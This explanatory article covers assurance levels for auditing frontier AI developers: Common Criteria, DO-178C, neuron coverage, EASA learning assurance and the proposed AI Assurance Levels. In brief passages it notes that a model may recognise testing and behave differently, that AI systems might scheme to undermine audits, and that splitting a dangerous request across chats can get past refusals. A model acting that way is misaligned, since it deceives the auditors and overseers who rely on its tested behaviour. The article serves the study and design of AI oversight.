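# Graded assurance methods for auditing frontier AI developers

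## What assurance levels are and where they come from

An assurance level is a grade for how much scrutiny supports the conclusion of an audit or evaluation. Accountants use such grades when they examine company reports, as do laboratories that evaluate security products for governments. Civil aviation has its own scale for software, DO-178C. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art.

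An audit starts from a claim, which is a statement about a system or an organisation that could be false. Suppose a frontier developer makes three claims. Claim A is that its deployed model refuses a defined class of dangerous request at least 999 times in 1,000. Claim B is that every grant of access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with a copy run the model) went through the approval that company policy requires. Claim C is that only accounts on an approved list can access the storage that holds the weights.

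Evidence is anything an auditor can examine that bears on whether a claim is true, such as test results, access logs, a mathematical proof, or an interview with the engineer who grants permissions. Assurance is justified confidence that the claim is true, based on evidence that someone has examined. Even excellent logs give no one outside the company any assurance until somebody reads them. The assurance level grades how thoroughly the auditor investigated the claim.

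### Testing, inspection and formal analysis

If a website is supposed to lock an account after five wrong passwords in a row, there are three quite different ways to check whether it does.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. A tester types five wrong passwords, then the right one, and sees whether the site lets her in. She can also enter the right password after the fourth failure, or wait an hour between tries. But she cannot try every sequence of events. If four kinds of event matter (a wrong password, a right one, an unlock by an administrator, an hour passing), there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of twenty events.

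Inspection means examining records, people, controls or internals, not only outputs. To check a login lockout, an inspector reads the code that counts failed attempts, finds out who can switch the lockout off, and checks whether anyone did. In an afternoon she may find something a tester would never hit, such as a second login page for the phone app that skips the counter. The quality of her conclusion depends on what she chooses to read and how well she understands it.

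Formal analysis means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated property for all inputs in a stated set. The analyst first needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Here it could be that whenever the account is open, the count of consecutive failures is four or less. That holds at the start, when the count is zero. A wrong password on an open account adds one, and if the count reaches five the account locks, so the property still holds. A correct password on an open account sets the count to zero. A locked account ignores passwords. An administrator's unlock opens the account and resets the count, and an hour passing changes nothing. Since the property holds at the start and no event can break it, it holds after any sequence of events.

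The proof takes only a few lines and replaces a trillion tests, but it covers only the model of the login system that the analyst wrote down. If the running code differs from that model, or the phone app has its own login page, an attacker can keep guessing passwords even though the theorem is true.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The simplest grading scale in wide use has two levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that reviewers and auditors in other industries give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than historical financial statements, uses both levels for sustainability reports and many other subjects. In financial reporting, the annual audit gives reasonable assurance, while a review of interim accounts usually gives limited assurance.

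Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to make that risk low, though never zero. For limited assurance, she does less work, often mainly questioning staff and checking whether the figures are consistent with each other, and accepts a higher risk that she has missed something.

The practitioner's wording depends on the level of assurance. A reasonable-assurance opinion takes a positive form, stating that in her opinion the company prepared the report in line with the stated criteria, in all material respects. In a limited-assurance conclusion, she says that, on the basis of the work done, nothing has come to her attention that causes her to believe the company did otherwise. For Claim B, a reasonable-assurance opinion would be that the developer did approve its access grants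 as policy requires. With limited assurance, the auditor would report only that she found no sign of an improper grant, which could be true even if she had examined very few grants.

The phrase "in all material respects" also needs care. Small errors in a set of accounts do not change the auditor's opinion. But Claim B covers every grant of access to the weights, and one improper grant could allow a theft, so the auditor and developer would have to agree beforehand on what counts as immaterial.

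### The seven levels of the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Patel (2026) describes the process in *SoK*, drawing on his time as an evaluator in an American laboratory. The vendor first writes a security target, which specifies the part of the product to be evaluated and lists the security functions the vendor claims for it. The vendor can base this document on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one category of product. An accredited laboratory then checks the product against the security target only, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate.

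How deeply the laboratory examines the product is a separate choice. Part 5 of the current text, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), each a package of requirements on the developer's evidence and the evaluator's work. Each level above the first replaces some of the previous level's requirements with stricter ones or adds new kinds of requirements. The last column of the table gives the strength of attacker that the product must resist in the evaluator's vulnerability analysis.

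| Level and title | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator does | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product as customers get it, its guidance documents, a basic specification and a short security target | Tests the product against the specification and searches public sources for potential weaknesses; needs no help from the developer | No stated strength |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Also a full security target, a basic design description and the developer's test results | Repeats a selection of the developer's tests and analyses the design and guidance for vulnerabilities | Basic |
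| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Also an architectural description of the design, fuller test coverage and evidence of controls on the development environment | Checks that the developer's tests cover the security functions and that the controls give some protection against tampering | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a complete interface specification, a modular design and the implementation of the security functions | Reviews the design and analyses a subset of the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
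| EAL5, semiformally designed and tested | Also semiformal versions of the specification and design, for a product with well-structured internals | Checks testing down to the level of modules and makes a methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate |
| EAL6, semiformally verified design and tested | Also a formal model of selected security policies and a complete mapping of the implementation | Makes a more comprehensive analysis of a layered, simple design | High |
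| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Also a formal specification and a formal presentation of the high-level design | Checks that the formal descriptions correspond and confirms all of the developer's test results | High |

Some design review begins at EAL2, based on a thin description, and gets deeper at each level up to EAL4, where the evaluator first sees code. Semiformal methods begin at EAL5. A semiformal description uses a notation with fixed rules and defined meanings, such as a state diagram, while ordinary prose is enough at lower levels. Formal methods begin at EAL6, with a mathematical model of some of the security policies, and extend at EAL7 to the specification and high-level design. Older accounts differ on where formal methods begin. Young's *Lecture 80*, a set of university slides, puts the start at EAL5.

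Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the code. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on the oddity that the high levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation. According to Part 5, EAL7 is also practical only for products whose security function is narrow enough for extensive formal analysis.

Most vendors stop well below that. According to the standard, EAL4 is probably the highest level a vendor can afford to retrofit to an existing product. Young puts an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. These figures are old, but they show how steeply cost and time rise with the level. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 1,619 certified products up to December 2021. The most common grade among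 them is EAL4+, where the plus sign means that the vendor added requirements from outside the standard package.

### Windows 2000 and the mild threat

None of these grades measures how safe a product is. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers often mistake a high grade for a sign that a product is secure, and the best-known case is Windows 2000.

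Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. The certification took three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the three editions the certificate covered, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific hotfix.

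In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a specialist in operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, examined the requirements used to evaluate Windows. They came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security. It expressly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro wrote that this meant keeping the machine off the internet, not using e-mail and installing nothing from a developer one did not trust completely. An EAL4 rating meant that evaluators had checked with some care that Windows met requirements too weak for ordinary use. He acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-type systems did no better.

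The profile itself required only EAL3. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Shapiro (2002) guessed that Microsoft had added just enough extra requirements to qualify for EAL4. If so, the extra money paid for a more thorough check against the same undemanding standard.

Shapiro also complained that EAL4 did not require evaluators to examine the software at all. He compared it to an accounting audit in which the auditor confirms that the paperwork exists but never checks the numbers. The blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) showed that this was wrong. The evaluation method at the time included a subset of the implementation in the EAL4 analysis and expected evaluators to keep sampling until they were confident in the product. The 2022 text still includes this subset. The accounting comparison is also hard to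 reconcile with Shapiro's own mailing-list message, in which he called the step from EAL3 to EAL4 significant because evaluators begin to examine the design documents.

Jarvis agreed with him about the profile, though. Its requirements came from an American defence standard of 1985, and Jarvis argued that nobody had claimed they were enough for a machine on the internet. That may be a fair defence of the profile, but it does little for a buyer who saw only the number. Claim A could have the same problem. An auditor might test the invented developer's model for a year, with every kind of access, and still learn little of use if the "defined class of dangerous request" contained only requests from people who made no effort to trick the model.

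Patel stresses that a certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration, and only to features inside the boundary that the vendor drew. He recalls a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a communication line. Researchers have also found critical flaws, including ROCA and TPM-Fail, in products with high assurance levels.

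### Why the United States dropped the levels

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up in 1997, runs the Common Criteria scheme in the United States. Within a decade, critics were calling it slow and expensive, and nobody could show how well its evaluations worked. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, found that NIAP had never collected data on the flaws its laboratories found. Officials blamed nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. They told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to two or three fixes on average, which is a real benefit if true. But of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 complained that the listed products were not the current versions.

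NIAP gave up EALs in the early 2010s. Its director, Janine Pedersen, told Federal News Network in *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* that the levels applied one generic scale to every technology, and that evaluation had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". Officials also found the levels too subjective, because two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results depending on what each decided to measure. Competition between vendors was another reason, according to Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*. Vendors chose their level partly by looking at their competitors', which led to an "arms race" up to EAL4+, the highest grade that all member countries recognised, and to rising costs and delays.

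NIAP replaced the levels with protection profiles, which cover particular types of product and specify the test activities. Under a rule called exact conformance, a vendor's security target must match the profile requirement for requirement, so every product in a category faces the same examination. In Patel's example, a vendor claims that its device supports twelve cipher suites, the combinations of algorithms that protect a connection. The evaluator tests them on a live connection and finds that the device supports nine. Two competent laboratories should get the same number, which answers the complaint about subjectivity fairly directly. NIAP's promotional brochure *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) credits the profiles with greater predictability, greater speed and lower cost, but gives no figures.

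Supporters of EALs do not seem to have answered NIAP directly, and their fullest defence predates its decision. Jarvis argued in 2004 that the levels let a developer or other sponsor match the time and money it commits to the confidence its customers want. He thought the framework was not to blame if buyers compared products by the number alone and never read the security target. Corsec, a consultancy that sells help with certification, wrote in support of the new profiles but conceded that buyers are right to think a higher EAL makes it more certain that a product does what its vendor claims. It said that most of the early profiles started from requirements close to EAL1, and that the tailored test activities then made up much of the difference.

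Some statistical evidence supports the value of deeper scrutiny. Janovsky and colleagues matched more than 5,000 active and archived Common Criteria certificates against a public vulnerability database, and found that particular security requirements correlate with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This correlation spans very different kinds of product, and it supports certain requirements within the packages more than the overall assurance level on the certificate. The international standard retains both approaches, since its 2022 revision added exact conformance and kept the seven levels.

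Evaluation against a profile also depends on someone having written a good one. If a profile omits a product's most-used features, the product can pass without anyone examining them. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* describes a February 2025 NIAP rule to prevent this, which requires a profile to cover a product's core functionality, "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". For a new kind of product, a technical community has to agree on the requirements and tests before any laboratory can begin, whereas an evaluator can apply an EAL to a security target that the vendor wrote from scratch.

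## What changes when the system is a learned model

A technical community can agree on requirements for a firewall because engineers designed it to follow rules they can write down. A large language model, the main product of frontier AI developers, has no such rules. It is a neural network that uses a long chain of arithmetic to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and its behaviour depends on billions of weights. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps that determine whether the model refuses a request.

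The difference between a learned model and ordinary software matters far more for Claim A than for Claims B and C. Ordinary software and office procedures control access to the weights, so an auditor can check them much as she would in a bank. Claim A concerns the learned model itself, which fits poorly with the assumptions behind the usual methods of software assurance.

### Six assumptions about software

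| Assumption | Hand-written software | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification exists | "Lock the account after five wrong passwords" settles every case | Developers write policies and examples, but no rule sorts every possible request into dangerous and harmless |
| Engineers can trace requirements to code | An engineer can point to the lines that count failed passwords | Engineers can trace a refusal to training data and methods, but not to weights that carry out one requirement |
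| People can read the parts | A reviewer reads a function and predicts what it will do | The weights are unlabelled numbers, and interpretability research explains only some of what they compute |
| Coverage is meaningful | A line that never ran points to untested behaviour | Almost any prompt runs the same lines |
| Changes have local effects | A new lockout rule leaves the billing page alone | Further training adjusts weights that many behaviours share |
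| The operating environment has limits | The login page accepts a few kinds of event | The model accepts any text, in any language |

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes several of the same gaps. It covers safety functions, the parts of a machine that keep it from hurting people, such as an emergency stop. The problems it lists for verification include the lack of a specification written in advance, behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts, and limited test coverage. It also notes that some established safety standards forbid AI.

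The missing specification causes problems before any testing starts. A medical student and a poisoner may use the same words to ask how a nerve agent affects the body. The developer can write a policy and have staff label thousands of example requests, which gives an auditor something to test against. But careful reviewers will still disagree about some requests, and therefore about whether the model passed.

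Traceability can also help engineers find code that serves no requirement, such as a secret login left by a programmer. When each requirement is linked to particular lines of code, they can look for lines with no such link and ask why they are there. An auditor cannot search a model's weights this way, because no weight belongs to a single requirement. If training has given the model a behaviour that nobody asked for, the auditor has to find it by other means.

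The effects of a change are also harder to contain in a learned model. After a programmer alters one module of a well-structured program, testers can concentrate on that module and the ones that use it. But training a model further to improve its French may also change the weights that produce its refusals, so a refusal rate measured before the training strictly applies only to the old weights.

Even the login page allows more sequences of events than anyone could test, so the size of the open environment is only part of the problem. But someone who reads the login page's code can group the sequences that the code handles in the same way and test one from each group. Nobody can do this with confidence for a language model, because a reworded request may get a different answer. A model may even recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

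### DO-178C and the MC/DC criterion

Researchers spent years trying to make coverage usable for learned models. The strictest coverage rules in wide use come from DO-178C, which American and European regulators rely on when they approve software for commercial aircraft. A DO-178C level follows from the worst effect that a failure of the software could have, whereas a vendor chooses its own EAL under the Common Criteria.

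| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as well as everything for B and C |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision in the code comes out both true and false |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew and possible injuries | Every statement in the code runs |
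| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If a part never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it brake after landing, if *a* and *b* are both true. Here *a* means that the aircraft is on the ground and *b* that the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough:

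| Test | *a*: on the ground | *b*: lever pulled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Deploy |
| 2 | True | False | Do not deploy |
| 3 | False | True | Do not deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *b*, and the result changes, so *b* affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for *a*. The fourth combination, with both false, is not needed to show this.

The weaker criteria can miss a serious mistake. Test 1 alone runs every statement. Adding the fourth combination makes the decision come out true once and false once, which satisfies Level B. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", and that program would deploy the reversers in flight when the pilot pulled the lever. Tests 2 and 3 each expose the error.

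Testing every combination of ten independent conditions in a decision takes 1,024 tests, while modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can take as few as eleven. Even so, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) describes a survey in which many aviation software developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Why running all the code proves so little

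The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. For each layer, it multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes them to the next layer. Everything particular to the model is in the weights.

Suppose the invented developer trains two networks with the same layout, one to refuse dangerous requests and one to answer them. Both use the same program, and a prompt that says only "hello" runs essentially every line of it, so the coverage report shows 100% for both models. MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in aviation, hardly helps, because the main decision in a simple network's code is whether a number is above zero, which has only one condition. A single prompt produces thousands of such numbers, some above zero and some below, and so satisfies the criterion.

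*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on real systems, including networks that steer cars and detect malware. For most of them, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that classical coverage measures therefore lose their ability to distinguish good tests from bad ones.

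### Neuron coverage, an attempted replacement

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network, and its output is a single number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed the threshold at least once) ÷ (all neurons)

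The single random inputs that ran all of the code reached less than 10% on this measure. DeepXplore therefore altered images and files step by step to both activate more neurons and make several networks trained for the same job disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so no human has to label the image. The method found thousands of errors in 15 models. One driving network turned correctly on a photograph of a road but steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

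Those errors were real, but it was less clear that coverage had helped find them. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on eight networks for recognising images or steering a car. They added a term to increase neuron coverage to two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a network gets it wrong. They generated 2,095 test suites with different settings and compared each suite's coverage with its quality.

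Only 2 of the study's 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 negative results) and to bias the networks' outputs towards certain classes (21 negative results). The coverage score also depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In the study's example of a six-neuron network, the same activations give 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

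This experiment is limited because it counts a defect only when an attack succeeds and uses networks far smaller than a language model. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not call the measure useless. They also cite research that questions how well ordinary code coverage predicts the defects that tests find. Still, an engineer can at least use ordinary coverage to find code that no test has run, and she learns much less from a neuron that no test has activated.

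Other work supported this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed the earlier successes mainly to the search for adversarial inputs, which would have found errors with or without high coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported that retraining models on tests generated to raise coverage did not improve the models' quality.

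Researchers nevertheless kept inventing variants. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six measures, including a version of MC/DC for networks. NLC, a leading successor from 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show with a small example in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that the NLC score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then changes with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when they have done enough.

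### Learning assurance in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has focused instead on scrutinising the data and the training, which it calls learning assurance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the term covers all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. This work must also give adequate confidence that the trained component performs as required, copes with disturbances and generalises, which means that it also works on inputs that were not in its training data.

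Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to the design and the code, and the right arm comes back up through tests of each stage. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define what the component must do and the conditions in which it will operate.
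2. They collect and label data, and divide it into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train the model.
4. They check the trained model against its requirements, which completes the first V.
5. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's own computers.
6. They check that the conversion has not made it worse, then test it as part of the whole system.

Under EASA's guidance, the data must be accurate, correctly labelled and complete enough to represent the intended conditions without critical gaps. The developer must also keep records that trace each version of the model back through its training run to the raw data. These records partly make up for engineers' inability to trace requirements to code. If the model misreads runways in snow, engineers can at least check how many snowy runways the training data contained.

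For generalisation, EASA asks for a bound with a number in it. One simple bound comes from a result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality. If a developer tests a finished model on *n* fresh cases, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 0.01, the last term is about 0.015. A network that gets 2% of the test cases wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. Using the formula doesn't require knowing how the network works inside, but the test cases must come from the same conditions as the cases the network handles in service.

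EASA also expects explanations suited to engineers and pilots, and recorded data for accident investigations. Its guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires training to finish before the model enters service. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at Levels A or B.

### The state of the rules in 2026

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal had a three-month consultation and covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it deliberately limits how critical the systems may be at first,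 and rules out continued learning in safety-related ones.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would write the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. At the end of May, the only 2026 proposal listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes.

The industry's own standard has also taken a long time. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019 as ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the American regulator, reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December 2026. The standard appears still to be a draft. Its first edition will stop at Level C and cover only supervised learning completed before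 deployment.

Outside aviation, TR 5469 describes the problems and possible solutions but imposes no requirements. When engineers cannot show directly that an AI system meets existing safety standards, it suggests dividing the system's creation into three stages and setting acceptance criteria for each. Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

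### From a cruising altitude to a chatbot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on a way to show that a neural network satisfies existing airworthiness rules. Collins Aerospace built the compact network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a computationally heavy algorithm. It gave the FAA evidence covering the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues treat the case as proof that learned systems can be certified, though one of the three authors works for Collins.

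The conditions were unusually favourable. The function was at Level D, because the pilot makes the decision. Its inputs presumably had known ranges, and the old algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any of them, which is close to having a complete specification. It is also sometimes possible to prove mathematically how small networks of this kind will behave.

A general-purpose model offers almost none of this. No list of operating conditions covers everything that people type into a chatbot, so nobody can say what complete training data would contain. The generalisation bound has a deeper problem, because it assumes that the cases in service resemble a random sample. People who want dangerous help deliberately choose prompts that get past the refusals. A model could refuse 9,999 of 10,000 sampled requests and still comply every time with someone who had found the right wording.

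Language models also learn in ways that the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves out. They train mostly on text without human labels, and developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to a second edition.

DO-178C grades software by the severity of a failure, so if a wrong answer could help someone kill thousands of people, the same logic would put Claim A at or near Level A. Regulators and industry have not agreed on any method for learned components at that level. The comparison is loose, since an attacker would still need skill and materials, while a fault in flight controls can bring down an aircraft by itself. But it would be odd to accept weaker evidence for a chatbot than for an autopilot simply because the chatbot is harder to assess.

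Parts of learning assurance do carry over. A frontier developer can record which data and training run produced each model, freeze the version under audit and keep the test cases out of training. It can also repeat the tests after converting the model for service. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, so the version customers use may differ from the one an auditor tested. Claim A already uses the idea of limited operating conditions, since it covers only a defined class of requests.

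Even in aviation, there is disagreement about how much weight such records deserve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ARP6983/ED-324 because it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. That objection seems stronger for language models. Good records can show that a developer looked carefully for errors, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether the model refuses 999 dangerous requests in 1,000 or only 900.

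## Choosing the assurance level for an audit

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the developer have to agree how deep it will go. The AI Assurance Levels are four standard options for that depth. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed them in a January 2026 paper with more than thirty co-authors. The paper came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute he founded to promote outside audits of AI developers. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

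### The invented developer

Suppose the developer that makes Claims A, B and C earns $800 million a year from one flagship model. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through an API. The developer also keeps a stronger research model for its own staff and has adapted a few versions of the flagship for large customers. Last year its managers granted access to the model weights 400 times.

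Claim A is about the flagship's refusals, Claim B about the approval of those 400 grants, and Claim C about who can get into the weight store.

### From a claim to a level

Brundage and co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They deliberately prescribe little beyond that, but their advice suggests a procedure:

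1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.
2. Ask who will rely on the conclusion, and what a wrong one would cost them.
3. Decide whether the audit must rule out deliberate deception or only catch mistakes.
4. Set the access, time and methods that this requires, and choose the level that fits best.

Stating the claim is harder than it seems. Claim A needs to specify whether "deployed model" includes versions adapted for large customers, and whether half an answer counts as a refusal. Claim C needs to specify whether the weight store includes backups. The security firm Trail of Bits told NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, that audits should measure performance against verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks. The accounting firm PwC suggested to the same agency that managers should assert compliance with a standard, and that an outsider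 should then give assurance on that assertion.

The people who rely on the conclusion may be customers, insurers, regulators or foreign governments. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand audits even where no law does, as The Decoder reports. Their losses from a wrong conclusion can be compared with the price of a deeper audit. With "very high uncertainty", the authors put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. Taking the middle of the lower range, AAL-2 costs about $550,000 extra. If a wrong conclusion would cost a customer $50 million, the extra work pays for itself once it lowers the chance of one by 1.1 percentage points:

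$550,000 ÷ $50,000,000 = 0.011

For a loss of $1 billion, a reduction of 0.055 percentage points is enough to justify the price. Nobody seems to have measured how much an AAL-2 audit lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion, so the calculation shows only the smallest reduction that would justify it. The calculation also combines costs that fall on different people. The developer usually pays for the audit, while outsiders may bear most of the loss, so a developer who is free to choose the level will probably set it too low.

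The risk of deception matters most when choosing a level, because audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. To rule out fraud, the auditor has to know that the developer has shown her everything that matters and that what she has seen is accurate. This is very hard to establish, because an employee can switch off a safety feature with a small change or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The model itself might also deceive her. In January 2026, Brundage and co-authors thought auditors had "at least a few months", already a short time, before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit.

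### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and co-authors call this an abstraction error, which happens when someone judges a whole developer by only one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. For example, the hypothetical developer's flagship model might satisfy Claim A while a research model available to hundreds of staff answers almost any request.

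Configuration drift can make a finding out of date even if the model's weights never change. A deployed model runs inside a system of filters, standing instructions, search tools and rules that route requests among models. If an engineer loosens one filter for some users a week after the audit, the refusal rate the auditors measured no longer applies to those users.

Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe together, a problem called non-compositional safety. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in one chat but answer it when someone splits it into harmless-looking questions across several chats. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low, so an auditor who tested only the model could overestimate the risk.

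Boundary mismatch occurs when a developer protects its public product well but its trade secrets badly. Claim C could be true of the weight store while a second copy of the weights sits in a poorly guarded experiment-tracking system. A thief who took that copy could run the model without any of the developer's filters, and Claim A would offer no protection. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft, according to the paper.

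They propose auditing the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance (who makes safety decisions and how). Someone who audits only Claims A to C should at least list the assumptions under which the flagship and the main weight store represent the rest of the company. Even then, the three claims cover only misuse and information security. The authors also want audits to consider unintended behaviour by AI systems and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

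### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box: mainly outputs, through an API | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box: also some internal information | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
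| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box: everything, including the weights | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-2 also depended on investment, in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' secrets.

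At AAL-1, the auditor works mostly from outside. She sends requests to several versions of the model through the API. She can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers and see the scores it gives to possible next words. She can also turn off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. She runs private tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and does some red-teaming, attacking the system as a malicious user would. To assess the organisation, she reads the documents she is given and interviews a few key people.

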